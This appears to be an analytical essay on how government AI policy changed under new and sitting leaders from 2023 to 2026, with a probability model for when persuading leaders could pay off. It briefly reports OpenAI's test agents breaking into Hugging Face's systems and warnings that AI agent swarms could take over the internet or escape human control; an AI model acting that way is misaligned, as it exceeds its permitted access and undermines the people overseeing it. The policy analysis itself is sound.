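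Goldfien suggests that researchers study every rivalry between states to learn how often different kinds of leaders seek and achieve better relations. Existing lists range from several dozen rivalries to more than a hundred. To estimate how often incumbents change their minds, researchers would also have to identify every leader whose policy was visibly failing, and record what each believed on taking office and whether the other side was offering anything better.

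## Government AI policy since 2023 under old and new leaders

Most governments had little policy on advanced AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Between then and December 2026, the United States changed presidents once and Britain changed prime ministers twice, while France, China and California kept the same leaders throughout. Much AI policy concerns frontier models, the most capable AI systems at any given time, which governments increasingly treat as a security matter. Hermann's scale, which runs from adjustment through changes in means and goals to a change of orientation, therefore fits AI policy reasonably well.

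### From Biden to Trump

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies training very large models to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. He also told his agencies to plan for continued American dominance in AI. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes the plan they published six months later as a blueprint for faster innovation and less federal scrutiny.

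The change of president explains this reversal well. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, so Trump took office already committed to repeal. It is much harder to say whether his beliefs or his supporters mattered more, because an opposition victory changes both. Kraus (2025) reports in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that some Republicans suspect that talk of AI safety is a cover for left-wing social causes. A Republican president with no views on AI might have dropped the order for that reason.

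Giving up mandatory reporting was a program change. It was arguably also a partial goal change, since Biden had tried to reduce AI's risks through international agreements, and Trump objected in his plan that too many such efforts promoted burdensome rules. But both presidents wanted to stay ahead of China, and Biden had expanded chip export controls for that purpose.

Policy changed less than the two presidents' language did. Biden's order gave the government no general power to block a new model. Trump kept the federal AI testing institute founded under Biden, though his administration renamed it and told it to guard against foreign regulation of American technology. In June 2026 he signed an order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models.

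That same month, the administration banned two of Anthropic's AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks. Officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. They had to rely on export control law because Congress had passed no AI safety law. The president had opposed AI oversight, but the ban was more forceful than anything in the order he revoked.

Trump's return also affected other governments. In 2023, the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers that drew heavily on promises companies had made to the Biden White House. The G7's 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety." Kraus suggests that leaders who wanted to calm relations with Trump may have hesitated to push policies he disliked. If so, a new leader in one country led incumbents elsewhere to change tactics, much as Stalin's death did in 1953. But Kraus also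 attributes the shift to competition with China, industry lobbying and AI's commercial success, and some governments had changed course before Trump won.

### Three British prime ministers

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and founded what became the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. He argued against rushing to regulate. Labour's Keir Starmer replaced him in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models.

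Starmer's government kept delaying the promised bill. In early 2025 it published a plan for exploiting AI's opportunities and, like the United States, refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. It also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. These changes adjusted Sunak's policy of testing models without legislating, but Britain kept more or less the same policy under a new leader and a new governing party with a different stated position on AI.

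Andy Burnham, also of Labour, became prime minister in July 2026. According to the Financial Times, which The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes, AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him at first. On November 30 he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a point where AI could improve itself beyond human control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists what he proposed:

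- An international agreement, the "Manchester Compact," for the G20 to adopt during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors.
- A cabinet committee on AI with Burnham as its chair.
- International standards that the AI Security Institute would publish for discussion.

A cyberattack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. The AI Security Institute had also recently sent him a letter about the growing risks, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that Saturday. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) adds that the Bank of England had warned about frontier models a week earlier, and that the national cybersecurity agency had told the country to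 prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure.

Burnham looks like one of Stein's uncommitted thinkers. He came to office without a settled view on AI, then faced a shock and a briefing from his own experts at almost the same time. Stein saw the same combination of turnover and conversion in Gorbachev. Tom Ough of UnHerd, also quoted in The Week, thought it took the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised." But a Politico journalist pointed to a more tactical reason, that Downing Street felt it had to show it was in control of the issue.

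The November conversion looks less sudden given two steps that came before the attack. At Labour's conference in the early autumn, Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" at the G20. In October his government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, as Elle Smith reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). Burnham himself said only that the issue had become more prominent since July.

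Burnham's government was still avoiding a dedicated AI law. At the same Labour conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Two days after Burnham's warning, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers still wanted an international agreement first. So far Burnham has made a large adjustment. If Parliament grants the inspection powers, British policy will have moved from voluntary to compulsory testing, which is a program change.

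The two British successions do not fit the coalition theory well. Policy barely changed when the governing party did, and it changed more when one Labour leader followed another. Starmer's continuity does fit Leeds and Mattes's finding that democracies are fairly consistent. The two successions are also not a fair comparison, because AI systems were far more capable in 2026 than in 2024. Starmer might have responded to the same attack in the same way.

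### A French incumbent and a new company

France reversed its position under the same president, Emmanuel Macron. In the first half of 2022, it proposed extending the European Union's draft AI Act to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. About 18 months later, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules and called for companies to regulate themselves. This was a year before Trump's second election.

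Kraus links the change to Mistral, a French AI company that raised 105 million euros in June 2023. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs. He warned that the costs of complying with the act could kill the company. Macron had supported startups since his election in 2017, so he didn't need to change his mind about anything fundamental to favor a different policy once France had a promising AI company.

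That makes it a tactical program change under domestic pressure. It had limited effect, because the final AI Act regulated general-purpose models anyway.

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, seems a similar case, though his position changed less than his actions suggest. In 2024 he signed one of the main American state laws on AI, but expressed reservations when he did. A year later he supported a federal moratorium on such laws.

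### What moved Newsom

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, moved in the other direction. On September 29, 2024, he vetoed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. California's laws matter well beyond the state because several leading AI companies are based there.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
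|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Enforcement | The state could sue over severe harm | Fines of up to $1 million for a violation |
| Anthropic's position | Benefits probably exceeded costs, after amendments | Endorsed it |
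| OpenAI's position | Opposed it | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |

SB 1047 would have made developers responsible for preventing disasters, while SB 53 mostly makes them disclose what they are doing about the risk. Companies found SB 53 easier to accept and opposed it less strongly. Because the bill's content and the industry's reaction changed together, we can't tell how much each mattered in Newsom's decision to sign SB 53.

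There is less evidence that Newsom changed his mind about the danger. In his 2024 veto message, he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. On the same day he asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help the state develop guardrails. In their final report, in June 2025, the experts recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, and SB 53 contains all three.

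Newsom's main public objection to SB 1047 doesn't fit that account. He said the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But SB 53 also applies only to models trained with enormous computing power, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom may have changed his mind about this, though it seems more likely that it was never his main reason for the veto, given how strongly much of the industry had opposed SB 1047.

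Federal politics may have mattered too. By September 2025, Trump had revoked Biden's AI order and Congress had considered banning most state AI laws. A Democratic governor with national ambitions had more to gain from filling the gap in federal rules than he had a year earlier, when a Democrat was president.

In 2026 Newsom signed another AI bill, SB 813. As State Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in 2025, independent organizations would certify the safety practices of developers who chose to apply. Such certification is closer to the audits in SB 1047 than anything in SB 53 is. Newsom signed the bill even though Trump had ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

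Under Newsom, California went from having no law on frontier models to passing one and then another, which is a program change by an incumbent. A changed bill and weaker industry opposition explain it better than a change of mind does. Newsom also avoided the usual political damage from a reversal. He had asked for expert advice on the day he vetoed the earlier bill, so he could sign SB 53 as the next step in his own policy. The leaders Croco calls culpable can rarely present a reversal as continuity.

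### Trump in the autumn of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. By September several heads of AI companies were calling for a slower pace, and Trump was answering reporters' questions about AI almost daily.

Trump was inconsistent about AI guardrails. On September 13 he warned against slowing down AI, but Duster (2026) reported in *Trump warns against slowing down AI* that he was not against some guardrails. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026). Still, John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, said he thought Trump was "not really dug in" (Kight, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, 2026).

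On September 25, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on safety standards that included independent audits. The standards are voluntary, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications wherever the law allowed.

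Republicans lost both houses of Congress on November 3. In an interview with CBS's *60 Minutes* recorded three days later, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails and was open to working with Democrats on them, but did not want to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) treated this as a possible opening, though it was unclear what safeguards he would accept. On November 19, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, as Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled* reported.

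Trump had said much the same about guardrails eight weeks before his November interview, and he took a harder line again within two weeks of it, so the interview is weak evidence that he changed his mind after the election. In the same interview, he conceded that his immigration crackdown might have been too tough, according to TheWrap's *Trump Grilled on Midterm Losses, His Own Mortality in ‘60 Minutes’ Interview*. He seems to have been generally more conciliatory that week, with a Democratic Congress on the way.

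Trump's stated belief about the danger hardly changed. Asked whether the risk was unreal, he said it was "not nearly as real" as people say, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026). He said the Justice Department could manage it, and claimed that the department had told the head of a big AI company to get ready to go to jail. That story is unconfirmed, but it is consistent with the June ban and the remark about a smart president. Trump appears quite willing to restrain a particular company, but he objects to general rules that would apply whoever was in charge.

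By December 2026, Trump had not reversed his policy. The accord was an adjustment, since companies were already policing themselves and now promised to do it with auditors. The dialogue with China was a modest program change, although it partly restored the lapsed AI talks that Biden's officials had held with China in Geneva in 2024.

Both are best read as tactical. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which a majority of voters said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote. In a September survey reported by IBTimes UK, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Those results would worry a president even if he believed that AI was perfectly safe.

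The new Congress will increase the pressure on Trump but can't easily overrule him. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 290 and 67 votes if every member voted, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. One bill with support from both parties would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a ban on superintelligent AI, thinks Trump can still be persuaded because "he changes his mind every day," as he told McQue (2026) in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*. If Sanders is right, a promise from Trump would be unreliable until he had signed something.

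### Why the company heads did not carry the president

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for outside scrutiny of AI companies and a jointly agreed slowdown. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Trump was suspicious because company heads rarely ask the government to restrain their own industry, though that rarity might have made the appeal persuasive. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

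People Trump trusted were also telling him the opposite. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, considered the risks overblown, and Trump called the fears "a hoax" in a live phone call to a conference where Huang was speaking. When Huang resigned during a scandal in November, Trump lobbied Nvidia's board, which reinstated him after 11 days. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals, and said that any company worried about its models was free to slow down on its own. Hermann's point about trusted sources applies here. Amodei was a poor messenger because the government had banned his company's models three months earlier and the Pentagon had tried to label them a security risk.

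The message conflicted with things Trump cared about more. AI investment accounted for a large share of economic growth in his second term, and stocks slipped on the first trading day after Amodei's essay. Trump also thought a slowdown would help China. Amodei's proposed remedy was to negotiate with China, but that is slow and unattractive to a president who believes he is winning a race.

Still, the company heads may have achieved something, since Trump accepted independent audits 17 days after Amodei's essay, and these are a weak version of the outside scrutiny Amodei wanted. In a second essay, published in November, Amodei asked for compulsory audits and for limits on models that fail safety requirements. Trump had accepted neither by early December.

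### China under one leader

Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, so a change of leader can't explain any change in its AI policy since 2023. In August 2023, China began requiring companies to assess the security of many public chatbots and register their algorithms with the government. Trump's claim that China has no guardrails is therefore wrong. But many of these rules are meant to control what people read and write, and they do little about the dangers that worried Amodei.

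China has also been willing to talk throughout. It supported an American resolution on AI at the United Nations in 2024, and that year Xi and Biden agreed to limit the role of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons. Talks with Washington lost priority after Trump returned to office, but he revived them in September 2026. Since Xi was in charge the whole time, the interruption was probably due more to the change of American president than to anything in Beijing. Turnover does not explain the revival, however, because Trump was still president. There is no good evidence of what Xi privately believes about the risks of AI.

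### Seven shifts and what they can prove

| Shift | Leader | Size of change | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| France opposes binding rules for general-purpose models, 2023 | Incumbent | Program change | Domestic pressure, tactical |
| Britain under Starmer, from 2024 | New, from another party | Adjustment | Mostly continuity |
| United States revokes Biden's order, 2025 | New, from another party | Program change, partly goal change | Turnover |
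| California signs SB 53 and SB 813, 2025–26 | Incumbent | Program change | Changed bill and weaker industry opposition |
| Trump's accord and dialogue with China, 2026 | Incumbent | Adjustment and a modest program change | Tactical |
| Britain under Burnham, 2026 | New, from the same party | Adjustment so far | Shock and expert advice to an uncommitted leader |
| China, 2023–26 | Incumbent | Adjustment | No visible reversal |

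Only one of the three new national leaders clearly reversed policy. Even if the three were a random sample of successions, the 95% confidence interval for the share of new leaders who reverse AI policy would run from about 1% to 91%. They are not a random sample, and two of them are British. The table includes incumbents who did something newsworthy or who lead a major AI power. It omits dozens of others who did not change their AI policies.

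There is even less evidence about the leaders' beliefs. For Reagan and Gorbachev, historians have diaries, Politburo notes and aides' memoirs, but for Newsom, Trump and Burnham they have only speeches, interviews and journalists' impressions, some of them days old. Newsom's private papers might show that something he learned in 2025 seriously frightened him, in which case the explanation in the table would be wrong.

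AI was also changing quickly, which makes it hard to compare a leader in 2023 with one in 2026. Cyberattacks using AI tools were still a forecast when Sunak was prime minister, but by the time Burnham spoke, one had disabled part of the government. Some of the most important entries are unfinished. The G20 won't vote on Burnham's compact until November 2027. If Trump signs a binding AI law before then, it would be a program change by an incumbent. But a Congress controlled by the other party would have written the law, so his signature alone would not show that he had come to believe in it.

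## When persuasion on AI can pay off

Donald Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029. Until then, anyone who wants American AI policy to change can try to persuade him or the people who might succeed him. The better choice depends heavily on how soon the change is needed.

### The odds for an incumbent and a successor

Suppose the sitting president has a chance c of converting in any given year, and the next president has a chance q of being open, meaning willing to adopt the new policy soon after taking office. The chance that the incumbent has converted within t years is 1 − (1 − c)^t. Just after the handover, T years from now, persuasion has failed only if the incumbent never converted and the successor isn't open. The chance of success by then is therefore 1 − (1 − c)^T × (1 − q).

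Nobody knows the true values, so the ones here are invented. Suppose c is 5% and q is 40%. Counting from the end of December 2026, mid-2028 is 1.5 years away and the handover is about 2.05 years away. The chance of success by mid-2028 is 1 − 0.95^1.5, or about 7%. By just after the handover, it rises to 1 − 0.95^2.05 × 0.6, or about 46%.

| Invented inputs | By mid-2028 | Just after the handover |
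|---|---|---|
| c = 5%, q = 40% | 7% | 46% |
| c = 10%, q = 40% | 15% | 52% |
| c = 5%, q = 50% | 7% | 55% |

For a deadline in mid-2028, work on the successor is useless and doubling c doubles the chance of success. For a deadline just after the handover, raising q by ten points helps more than doubling c. If the two deadlines are equally likely and both improvements take the same resources, doubling c is slightly better. Raising q is better only if the chance of the mid-2028 deadline is below about one in three.

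The 46% also depends on the successor keeping whatever the incumbent has changed. If every new president dropped the old one's AI policy, the figure would be 40%, however successful the efforts to persuade Trump had been. A president who is persuaded also needs time to act. Gorbachev gave his speech at the United Nations more than three years after he became general secretary. If the next American president needs one year, persuading the candidates can't change policy before January 2030.

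An agreement between the United States and China requires both governments to be willing, so their chances multiply. If Xi Jinping's government had a 50% chance of accepting, the 7% would fall to about 4% and the 46% to 23%. Persuasion would then help more on the more reluctant side. With Washington at 7% and Beijing at 50%, raising Washington's chance by ten points would add five points to the chance of an agreement, while raising Beijing's by ten would add less than one.

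Multiplying the probabilities that each leader is willing is too pessimistic if each becomes more willing when he thinks the other is. Beijing may be the less reluctant side. Seth Herd notes in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (2026) that Xi's keynote at this year's World AI Conference called for measures to "forestall loss of control." But a keynote requires very little of Xi, and he has not yet had to give anything up for it.

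### AI forecasts and the political calendar

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the "automated coder," the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a later update, the project said its timelines had shortened slightly further.

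A median of mid-2028 means about an even chance that the milestone arrives while Trump has at least half a year left in office. That is well above one in three, so under this forecast and the invented inputs above, persuading the incumbent deserves more effort than its poor odds suggest. But the automated coder is only a rough stand-in for the deadline. Rules might be needed well before the automated coder arrives, or the dangerous systems might come years after it.

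Herd expects them later. He thinks the most careful predictions put much of the probability in the 2029–2033 presidential term, and he cites *AI 2040*, a scenario from the same AI Futures Project. The two views are compatible, since AI might replace programmers some time before it can escape human control. If Herd is right about the dates, the next president is the main person to persuade.

If the deadline is later than 2033, a second successor could take office before it. With the same invented inputs and a 40% chance that each new president is open, the chance of success after two handovers is about 68%, even if nobody converts in between. Advocates with that much time could reasonably spend less of it on individual politicians and more on officials and on laws that are hard to repeal.

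| Date | Event | Leader at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Democrats take control of Congress; Gavin Newsom's term as governor of California ends | Trump; Newsom |
| Spring 2027 | French presidential election | Emmanuel Macron, who can't run for a third term in a row |
| Autumn 2027 | Chinese Communist Party congress, if the party keeps to its five-year rhythm | Xi Jinping |
| November 2027 | G20 vote on Britain's proposed AI compact | Andy Burnham |
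| First half of 2028 | American presidential primaries | Trump, who can't run again |
| November 7, 2028 | American presidential election | Trump |
| January 20, 2029 | American handover | Trump |
| By August 2029 | British general election | Burnham |

In China, the congress may well give Xi another five years as party leader. Persuaders have no handover date to plan around, so only c matters for now, and outsiders have very little idea what it is. The congress will still matter to them because it will choose a new Politburo, and some of the people who advise Xi on technology may change.

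In France, by contrast, the next president will take office about 20 months before America's, and the candidates have only a few months left to settle their positions. No French president can slow American or Chinese companies, but Macron's change of course in 2023 shows how much a government can shift European negotiations.

### Before candidates commit themselves

A future president is easiest to persuade before she has taken a public position she would have to reverse. In the United States, that time is running out. The Free Press' *Welcome to the 2028 Democratic Primary* (2026) describes the "invisible primary," the period between the midterm elections and the first campaign speeches, when party leaders used to line up money and endorsements behind a favorite who almost always won the nomination. Democrats have no such favorite now. Well over a dozen Democratic politicians attended a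 conference in Denver in November to be looked over as possible candidates.

Many of the 2028 Democratic hopefuls took positions on AI in a hurry. On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. According to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026), at least 22 elected leaders called for legislation within 24 hours, including several possible candidates such as Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut. Representative Ro Khanna went further than most, proposing a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models.

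Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said a capable president would send inspectors into AI laboratories and lead the world toward an AI treaty (Colvin, 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*). On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered his state to speed up a law on independent oversight and "kill switches" that let developers shut their systems down.

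Politicians who adopt a position within a day have probably not thought it through, so these statements are poor evidence of belief, but they are still useful to advocates. Herd expects every candidate to sound cautious about AI by the general election. He therefore thinks the real choice between them happens in the primaries, and that advocates should look for candidates or convince them "now through 2027." He also suggests that candidates who say they are worried will tend to become worried, partly because they hire people who are. That is plausible for someone with no earlier view, though nobody seems to have tested it on politicians and AI.

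Advocates can't put equal effort into persuading everyone who might become president. A reader who commented on Herd's essay roughly estimated the odds of becoming president at 22% for JD Vance, 13% each for Marco Rubio and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 11% for Ossoff and 9% for Newsom. In the calculation above, q is an average over everyone who might win, weighted by such odds. If a briefing made Vance 30 points more likely to be open, q would rise by 6.6 points. The same change in Newsom would raise it by 2.7 points, and in a candidate with 3% odds, by 0.9 points. The reader therefore advised against trying to make an unknown but well-informed politician president in two years, and Herd agreed.

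Odds for the 2028 election are unreliable this far ahead. La Opinión's *Mayoría de estadounidenses cree que un demócrata ganará la presidencia en 2028* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans in a poll taken days after the midterms expected a Democrat to succeed Trump, and 28% a Republican. These expectations may reflect the last election more than they predict the next. It would still be unwise to plan for only one party winning.

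Vance and Rubio are quite different prospects for persuasion. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, finds Vance's views remarkably consistent. In Paris in February 2025 he warned European leaders against burdensome rules, and in September 2026 he said that the companies' appeals for oversight felt like a "Trojan horse." Rubio has said almost nothing about AI, as Herd's reader noted. Recent surveys put him about level with Vance among Republicans, according to Cyprus Mail's *Vance lays out early 2028 pitch, signalling path beyond Trump* (2026). Of those in the race with a serious chance of winning, Rubio is therefore the closest to being uncommitted on AI. But he has been hostile to the Chinese government for many years, so a briefing on how powerful AI could become might only convince him that the United States has to build it first.

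Few voters treat AI as a priority, so candidates have less need to make promises about it. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll before the midterms, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers as the issue that mattered most to their vote (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). Yet many people have an opinion when asked. Bull (2026) reports that 64% agreed that AI is developing too fast (*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

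Voters have acted on their dislike by opposing data centers. On Election Day they approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data center construction, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. In a survey the article describes, 28% of Americans raised the environment when asked about data centers, while only 13% raised a general distrust of AI and the industry. A candidate could satisfy most of these voters by protecting their water and electricity bills, without addressing what the most capable models might do. Ocasio-Cortez comes close to this. She has proposed halting data center construction while treating AI itself, in the words of Herd's reader, as a bubble.

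AI companies have noticed the same opportunity. The day after the midterms, OpenAI's head of global affairs published *Special Edition* (Lehane, 2026), an essay with five questions for anyone thinking of running in 2028. Candidates will hear from the industry early and often, and advocates who wait until the nominees are chosen will be talking to people who already have an AI policy.

### The first months in office

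The winner of the next American presidential election will have 74 days before the handover to choose the people who will run the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office. A new president who is open to a different AI policy but appoints officials who dislike it will spend much of the first year fighting them. Gorbachev avoided some of that by replacing his foreign minister within about four months of taking power.

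At this stage, an advocate mostly needs the names of people who could fill the posts and a draft order or bill that a lawyer has already checked. Soviet specialists had written about new thinking for years before a general secretary asked for it. Herd argues that a president can do a great deal to AI companies by executive order, without waiting for Congress. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order on his first day back in office supports that, but it also shows how short-lived such an order can be.

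How freely the next president can change Trump's AI policy will depend on who wins. A Democrat could abandon it without admitting a mistake. Vance and Rubio both serve in Trump's administration, so in Croco's sense they would share responsibility for what it did, and Vance has defended its approach from the start. If either of them wins, advocates shouldn't count on the break with past policy that a new leader sometimes brings.

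New leaders also have too much to do. AI seems to have been a minor matter for Burnham during his first months. A president who takes office during a war or a recession may spend only a few minutes on AI in the first six months. A short briefing that keeps her from making a careless promise may then be more useful than a long one that tries to persuade her.

### After a visible failure or shock

Some advocates put less hope in Trump or the candidates than in preparing for an AI accident or attack that will make governments pay attention. They think such an event will change minds only if people in government already know what to look for, recognize it quickly and have an obvious next step. So they recommend talking repeatedly with several hundred influential officials, advisers and journalists in many countries, publicly predicting what might go wrong, and having a proposal ready to use.

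This approach fits the timing model if c depends on both the chance of a serious incident in a given year and the chance that the incident converts the leader. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first chance is 25%. If an incident converts an unprepared president one time in ten, incidents add 2.5 percentage points to c. If preparation raises that to one in five, they add 5. The preparation would also help under the next president, at least where the officials involved are career staff who keep their jobs.

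Burnham's warning in November gives this some support, since his own experts had briefed him around the time of the cyberattack. Colvin reports that Trump, by contrast, dismissed the September warnings as a "HOAX." Better preparation might have changed some of his advisers' minds, but it's hard to believe it would have changed Trump's.

Military AI is one area that lacks this preparation. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war. ("SI," for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) He expects lethal mistakes to happen repeatedly until a catastrophic one forces everybody to reconsider. Writing those scenarios now would take few resources, and officials could use them after a first mistake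 instead of guessing.

A shock can also push policy the wrong way. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Carter more confrontational. If AI tools shut down an American power grid and the attackers turned out to be Chinese, a president might well respond by speeding up American AI development. Some people who want governments to take AI more seriously worry about this. A government that understands how much power advanced AI could bring, but not that it might lose control of the AI, could be more dangerous than one that pays little attention.

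Herd suspects that making AI companies liable for harm might prevent small accidents that would have alerted the public to larger dangers. A reader replied that forgoing liability for that reason would be like driving without a seatbelt so that minor crashes would teach you to be careful. The reader's argument is stronger, though Herd's worry has some force if current safety methods are bound to fail later. Advocates who left people exposed to harm to teach a lesson would deserve to lose their audience.

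### When an incumbent can call it consistency

Campaigners who concentrate on Trump reason that if an agreement with China has to come before 2029, he would have to sign it for the United States. He decides quickly, he can ignore his own party, and a historic deal may appeal to a president whose party has just lost Congress. These campaigners would work through people he already listens to. If he left office early, Vance would take over, and some of this work would carry over to him.

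Their critics answer that a leader's record is the best guide to what he will do next. Unpopularity may make a dramatic success more attractive to Trump, but his own decisions made him unpopular, and poor polls don't make his next one more likely to be cautious. The AI companies can also spend far more on reaching him than any advocate can. These are good reasons to keep c low in the calculation, but not to set it at zero, since even a small chance is worth something when the alternative can't arrive in time.

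Trump will probably change policy most easily if he can describe the new policy as his old one. In Shenzhen in November he called AI "almost completely good" but added that it had "some bad elements," and that "we have to be careful," VOA reports. He objects to what he calls globalist regulation, but a bargain between two presidents is different, and he has already begun one with Xi. The dialogue they agreed on in September was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and providing a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

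Leaders could expand each of those aims without admitting a mistake. The two governments could turn shared testing practice into common tests, then require models to pass them. At home, Trump could present compulsory audits as the enforcement of an accord he persuaded six companies to sign, and Newsom could present SB 53 similarly. Trump's reputation might also help, since voters tend to forgive a hawk for a concession they would hold against a dove.

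Vance has also left himself room to change his position. On December 1 he warned students in Alabama that unregulated AI could turn Americans into "wage slaves," Cyprus Mail reports. In the same speech he said that superintelligence "will be just fine" as long as people remember that "man must be in control of the robots," according to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*. He suspects large companies of wanting rules that shut out smaller rivals. A proposal would at least avoid that objection if it applied only to the few largest developers and someone other than those developers brought it to him.

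A change of this kind would be tactical and might not last, but that may not matter much for a deadline in mid-2028. Suppose that each year Trump has a 5% chance of converting and a further 10% chance of agreeing to the policy for tactical reasons. The chance of getting the policy by mid-2028 is then about 22%, three times what it would be if advocates accepted only a sincere conversion.

### Objections to persuading leaders

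If state interests bind every leader, persuading any of them is wasted effort. RMF24's *Te dwa zjawiska zdefiniują 2027 rok*, a Polish summary of The Economist's forecasts for 2027, gives global cooperation on AI little chance because both the United States and China regard technological primacy as the key to success. This objection is serious, and the calculation can include it. If national interest would block an agreement 60% of the time no matter who governed, the 46% would fall to about 18%. The early and late figures would shrink in the same proportion, so the choice between incumbent and successor would stay the same. The lower odds would, however, weaken the case for putting everything into an agreement rather than into rules that one country can adopt alone.

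Herd disputes that interest favors only racing, and thinks both sides could quite plausibly negotiate a slowdown. Another reader argued more bluntly that a president who thought AI might kill his own family would act against it even if voters were indifferent and the companies spent billions. A third replied that every successful politician has met many groups who each believe their cause is the most important in the world, and has learned to tune them out. The last two could both be right, because a president who came to believe AI was that dangerous would probably act on it, but persuading one is harder than people who already believe it tend to assume.

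The next president might also be worse, so a modest agreement now may be better than the hope of a strong one in 2029. This matters most for advocates who would give up on persuading Trump. Vance, who has the best odds of anyone on the list above, opposes regulation more firmly than Trump has in some of his interviews. Herd is fairly hopeful about Vance because he has publicly changed his mind on several large questions, though a politician who moves toward the winning side of his party may only be acting tactically.

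Concern about AI could also become partisan. One of Herd's readers thought that a candidate who raised AI safety in a speech would do so to score points, and would make the other side hostile to it. Herd proposes directing more advocacy at conservatives while voters' opinions are still evenly spread. There isn't much time for that, because Democrats are already campaigning on the issue, and Vance warned in his Alabama speech that the next Democratic president would preside over the worst censorship in American history unless Congress protected free speech from AI. If a policy is identified with the Democrats, the next Republican president would revoke it on the first day in office, as happened to Biden's order.

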